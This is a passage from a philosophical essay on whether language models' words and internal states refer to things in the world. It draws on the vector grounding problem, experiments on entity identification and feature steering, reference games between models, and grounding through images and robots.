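Leighton is therefore largely right. Pepp agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that a model's words do not get their meaning from a mind behind them, but she disagrees with them about whether words need such a mind to have meaning. No experiment on a model could show which of them is right.

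The second premise is easier to test with evidence than the first. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit belief about a word's meaning as internal units that correspond to things, have properties that vary systematically with the properties of those things, and help produce what the speaker says. They deny that models have such units, partly because of a claim about how models encode "bat" that is true only of the first stage of processing. If researchers found such units in a model, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to add a condition or give up the premise.

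## What tests of language models' behaviour and internal states show

If researchers found a pattern of activity inside a model that appears whenever the model processes a sentence about Paris, they would have something like the internal units that Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for. They would still have to explain why the pattern is about the city and not just about the word "Paris" and the words that usually surround it. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose an explanation in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first circulated in 2023, published in a journal in 2026).

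The title of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper "The Vector Grounding Problem" adapts Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" of 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more Chinese characters, so the learner never gets from the characters to things. Language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, but a model that has received only text seems to be in the same position. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that its internal states can still be about things, whether or not anybody interprets them. They do not claim that models understand language or have minds.

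### Five senses of "grounding"

Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different connections, which the table illustrates with "Paris".

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it represents | A model's state for "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and the system's representations of sights, sounds or movements | The state for "Paris" and an image of the Eiffel Tower |
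| Relational | A representation and other representations of words | "Paris" and "France" or "capital" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of what they say | A user and a chatbot agree that they are discussing the Paris in Texas |
| Epistemic | A representation and stored knowledge | "Paris" and an entry in a database of cities |

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding connects words to things in the world. If a model connects "Paris" with an image of the Eiffel Tower, we can still ask what makes the image about that tower, much as Putnam asked about images in people's minds. A database entry raises the same question. They allow a partial exception for logical words such as "and".

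Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that the referential sense of grounding is the relevant one, but thinks the problem remains unsolved. Cojocariu holds that organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them. On that view, measurements of a model's internal states are probably irrelevant. But Luke has never encountered Peano either, so anyone who thinks encounters are essential has to explain how Luke's other encounters help him refer to Peano.

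### What a state for "Paris" would need

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. The first is that the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. A model's state for "Paris" can do this indirectly, because people who live in Paris or visit it write about it, and developers train the model on what they write. If the Louvre were in Lyon, people would have written different sentences, and training would have left the model in a different state. The indirect route is not an objection in itself, since most people have learned about enriched uranium only from others.

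Every effect carries information about its cause, so a language model's internal state must do more than carry information about Paris in order to represent it. The model must also use that information, so that the state affects what it writes about Paris. Finally, it must be possible for the state to represent Paris wrongly. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a machine at a concert is not a false representation of fire.

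The second condition is meant to make room for error. Past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why animals still have hearts and why pumping blood is the heart's function. A heart that fails to pump is still a heart, but a defective one. Similarly, some brain cells have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent when an optical illusion makes them respond where there is no edge. To meet the condition, a model's state for Paris must have survived training *because* it carried information about the city. If that state then became active in a conversation about Paris, Texas, and the model recommended the Louvre, the state would have misrepresented the topic. So the fact that models make things up does not show that their states are about nothing.

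### What training selects

The hardest question for this account is whether training satisfies the second condition. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. In one common method, people compare two answers to a question, and the training makes the preferred answer more probable. If they prefer accurate answers, training will tend to preserve internal states that help the model place the Louvre in Paris rather than Lyon. The model's success then depends on where the Louvre actually is. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such training can give internal states the function of carrying information about the world.

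But raters can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If they all shared a mistake about Paris, training would favor states that reproduced it. So it is not obvious whether training selects for accuracy about the city or for agreement with the raters. Raters are mostly right about Paris because of what Paris is like, so one could argue that training selects for accuracy and that agreement is a by-product, like the noise a heart makes as it pumps blood. The comparison is not quite fair, because the noise never helped keep an animal alive, whereas the raters' approval is what training rewards.

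Grindrod raised a different objection. Models trained only to predict text are already impressive, so it would be odd if later training, a relatively minor procedure, made the difference between states that are about things and states that are not. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having meaningful states are separate matters, since quite simple animals have such states. This answers Grindrod well, but the model may have formed its state for Paris while learning to predict text, and the later training may have changed it little.

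They argue more tentatively that text prediction can sometimes select for the right function by itself. Each situation can be described in many ways, so keeping track of the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorizing descriptions. In their best example, from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, and it developed an internal record of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then altered that record so that one player's piece counted as the other's, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

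Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that Othello is a favorable case, because strict rules determine which moves are possible. No such rules ensure that what people write about Paris is true. When the next line of a guidebook contains an error, a model does best by predicting the error. Keeping track of facts about Paris must usually help, since most guidebooks are right about most things, but a prediction succeeds only if it matches the text.

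The second condition concerns a model's history, so examining its internal states alone could not establish reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Wheeler, imagine an accidental duplicate of a trained model. They hold that the duplicate's states would represent nothing, even though every measurement of it would match the original. Experiments can show that a state carries information and that the model uses it, but evidence about selection has to come from how the developers trained the model.

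### Keeping two Georgias apart

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether models internally distinguish different entities that share a name. They examined five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B, all small by today's standards. Labels in their texts showed what each name stood for, such as whether "Oxford" meant the place or the university. These models process text from left to right, so their internal state at a name can't reflect the words after it. The researchers therefore gave the models each sentence twice and recorded the internal state at the name's second occurrence.

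The researchers then measured how well the internal states for one thing clustered together and stayed apart from those for other things. On a scale where 1 would be complete separation, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 for ambiguous names, much better than an older method that represents a word by the same numbers in every sentence. Llama-2 7B, one of the five models, processes text in successive layers, and its score rose from 0.38 at the start to 0.87 at the eighth layer. Its internal states for Georgia the country and Georgia the U.S. state were mixed together at first but clearly separate by the eighth layer.

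The opposite problem, in which one thing has several names, was harder for the models, which scored between 0.66 and 0.8. They did worst when the names looked very different, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

This evidence concerns internal states rather than words or intentions. Like the earlier work on BERT, it counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from the fixed code for "bat". However, Sakata and colleagues first reduced each state to 20 numbers with a statistical method that uses the labels to find the best way to separate the named things. The scores therefore show that a researcher can find the distinction in the states, but not that the model relies on it. They also report that better separation went with better word prediction, which gives some reason to think the model does rely on the distinction.

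*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether five models could tell if historical records from the Mongol world concerned the same person. One set of five items paired records of different people with identical names. Given only the names, no model got any of the five right. Given evidence about dates, relatives and political circumstances, the models got every decision right except one, in which a model declined to decide.

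The failure with names alone is little evidence about models, since nobody can tell two people apart by a name they share. The success with evidence shows that models' answers can depend on facts about the people as well as their names. This is relevant to how consistently a model's words stay about one person, but it does not support the description theory of what names refer to. A historian also uses dates and relatives to find out which man a record is about, but the dates need not be what makes the name in the record refer to him.

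A test of this kind needs controls, because a model that answers "the same person" too readily will do well whenever that is the right answer. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), which investigates models' failures to match a person's name in the Devanagari and Latin alphabets, includes a control for each of its 601 matching pairs, made up of the names of two different people. These two people nearly always share an occupation, so a model cannot rely on occupation to tell them apart.

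Sometimes a text does not settle what a name stands for. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) took real people's names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, an organization, a disease or a mineral, and put them into two-sentence texts that would suit either reading. The test has about 60,000 items and is meant to show that models can fail to recognize a name even in a very short text. We could ask a person who wrote one of these texts what she had meant. If a model wrote it, the neighboring sentences could not settle what the name stood for, though Mandelkern and Linzen hoped they usually would. A difference in the model's internal states, like the one between the two Georgias, might settle it.

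Descriptions pose a separate problem because a reader may have to interpret them in steps. For example, a reader has to identify Boris's mother before working out whom "the friend of Boris's mother" refers to. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) tests models and people on the Personal Relation Task and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. This is evidence about how models interpret other people's phrases, but it doesn't show whether models' own words refer to anything.

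### Playing reference games

Researchers have also adapted the games in which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students agreed on descriptions of abstract figures. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), one model plays the speaker and another the listener. Both see the same images and a record of earlier rounds. The speaker also sees which image is the target and writes a phrase for it, and the round succeeds if the listener picks that image. Each image is the target once in each block of rounds, so the pair can reuse a phrase that worked. As the title indicates, models form conventions when communication has to succeed with little effort.

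*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) uses a version of the game without pictures. It tracks whether messages get shorter and whether the speaker keeps introducing new words for the same item. People who played the game showed the trends expected from earlier studies of human conversation. Both studies train models to form conventions, which suggests that models do not form them very reliably without training.

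In the third of these studies, *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), a person describes a tangram figure with a phrase such as "lady facing right, diamond head" and a machine has to find it. The machine keeps an explicit record of which agreements about descriptions must, might or must not hold. Engineers designed this record, so the study is about how to build a partner for people and gives little evidence of what language models develop by themselves.

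These games are evidence mainly about words. If two models settle on "diamond lady" for one figure, the phrase gains a shared use, like the students' "stair climber". Neither model found that use in its training text. But Lewis's account of convention also requires beliefs and expectations, which the games do not test. They also do not show what the speaker intends. The experimenter chooses the target, so we know which image the phrase is for without finding out what, if anything, the model had in mind. This makes the games clearer than the case of "Marion Starlight", but less informative about intention.

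### Changing the country a model writes about

Hattiangadi and Schoubye required that an internal unit help produce what the speaker says. To test this, researchers have to alter the unit and see whether the output changes. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with features, which are patterns that researchers extract from a model's internal activity. It identified groups of features for countries, such as China and Nigeria, and for the relations that come up in questions about countries. The researchers then tried to steer the model's answers by altering either a whole group or only the feature in it that had the greatest effect.

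| What the researchers tried to change | Success with the whole group | Success with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 96% | 83% |
| The relation | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

Changing the model's internal states changed its answers, which is better evidence than clustering that the model uses those states. The experiment also suggests that no single unit stands for China. But it does not establish that the features are *about* China. They might instead reflect what people tend to write in texts that mention China, and altering them would presumably change the answers in the same way.

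Hattiangadi and Schoubye also required that a unit's properties vary systematically with those of the thing it stands for. In earlier work relevant to this requirement, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) recovered information about places and times from models' internal states. Together, the experiments suggest that models have states that correspond to particular things, reflect some of their properties and affect what the models write, but they do not show all of this for one name in one model. Even if researchers did show it, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that Sita's concept of a bat leads her to speak because of what she believes and wants, and that a group of features has no such connection. It would be reasonable to require that connection, but this would be a condition on intentions, about which these experiments provide very little evidence.

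### Images, robots and tools

Harnad's dictionary and Bender and Koller's octopus illustrate what a system could learn from text alone. A model that also receives images can describe a photograph of Green's beach ball. If it writes "that ball", the phrase may get its referent from the photograph rather than from the training text. So critics can no longer assume that a model is connected with things only through other people's words, although this does not affect Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument.

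Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images are necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. CLIP, a program from 2021, learned to match pictures with captions. Its states carry information about the things in the pictures, but training rewarded it only for correct matches, so it is doubtful that the states acquired the function of representing those things. The same difficulty can arise with robots, as in SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model divided instructions into simple steps and a separate controller carried them out. The language model learned nothing from whether the steps succeeded, so adding a body did not change what its states were about.

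In newer robots, by contrast, some of the model's internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that change its surroundings in the intended way. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the models of the company Physical Intelligence, which are trained on a combination of images, language and records of movement.

Training a model on the results of its actions in software could have a similar effect. Suppose an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, has to book a table for someone visiting France, and it books one in Paris, Texas. It has failed even if a rater would have approved of every sentence it wrote. Training on such outcomes would reward successful bookings rather than agreement with raters' beliefs, which would partly answer the objection that preference training selects only for that agreement.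 Giving an already trained model access to a booking website would not answer the objection, because its internal states would not have been selected for success at booking.

When a language model uses tools, it is also less clear what does the referring. An agent may keep a customer's name and address in a file and look them up when needed. Its use of the name is connected to the customer through the file, much as the bank's messages to the two Samuels depended on a form. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, a planning component, or the whole system, and suggest that different parts may get their content in different ways.

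### Whether usable information is reference

In the preprint *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee suggests that the usual picture of reference as a hook between word and thing is too simple even for people. We cannot look into other people's minds to check what "Paris" is attached to, so we decide that they are talking about Paris because they distinguish it from other places, accept corrections and can return to the same topic later. Rhee calls the organized set of these abilities and associations a referential profile. The profile for "Paris" includes the city's status as the capital of France, its museums and its history, and different conversations draw on different parts of the profile.

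Rhee argues that people's dealings with Paris leave traces of this profile in what they write, and that training turns these traces into numerical relations spread across the model. The words around "Paris" then activate the relevant part of the profile, or a different profile if the topic is Paris, Texas. Rhee concludes that models may have a numerically structured form of reference that derives from human practice, but he does not claim that they refer as people do.

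The proposal fits the experiments well. If profiles are spread across a model and depend on context, the two Georgias should separate as the model processes the surrounding words, and a group of features should steer its answers better than one feature. But we would expect the same results if the model only had information it could use. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, which a scientist can use to reconstruct a drought, but they do not refer to the rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that usable information is not enough for reference, so they add the condition about selection.

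Rhee relies instead on correction. A profile makes some statements about Paris appropriate and others mistaken, so a person who says that Paris is the capital of Germany can expect an objection. Tree rings have nothing like this. But the people who object are already talking about Paris, and the model's profile seems to take its standard of correctness from them. Rhee could answer that this is what "derivative" means. In that case, the proposal describes how a model organizes the reference it inherits but needs something like Koch's account to explain how the model inherits it.

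Requiring selection may not exclude enough systems either. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states lead to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that such a controller represents, for example, the temperature of an oven, since they already hold that brain cells represent edges without understanding anything. But if referential grounding is that common, we learn less about a language model by finding it there than it first seemed.

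These tests also raise the possibility that a model's states represent things that do not match any human concept. A model's state for "Paris" might track a region that includes Versailles and the airports, because travelers write about them together. If the model then writes that Paris has two million inhabitants, it is unclear what "Paris" refers to. The sentence is about the larger region and is false if the word gets its referent from the state that produced it, but it is about the city and is true if the referent comes from the name's history.
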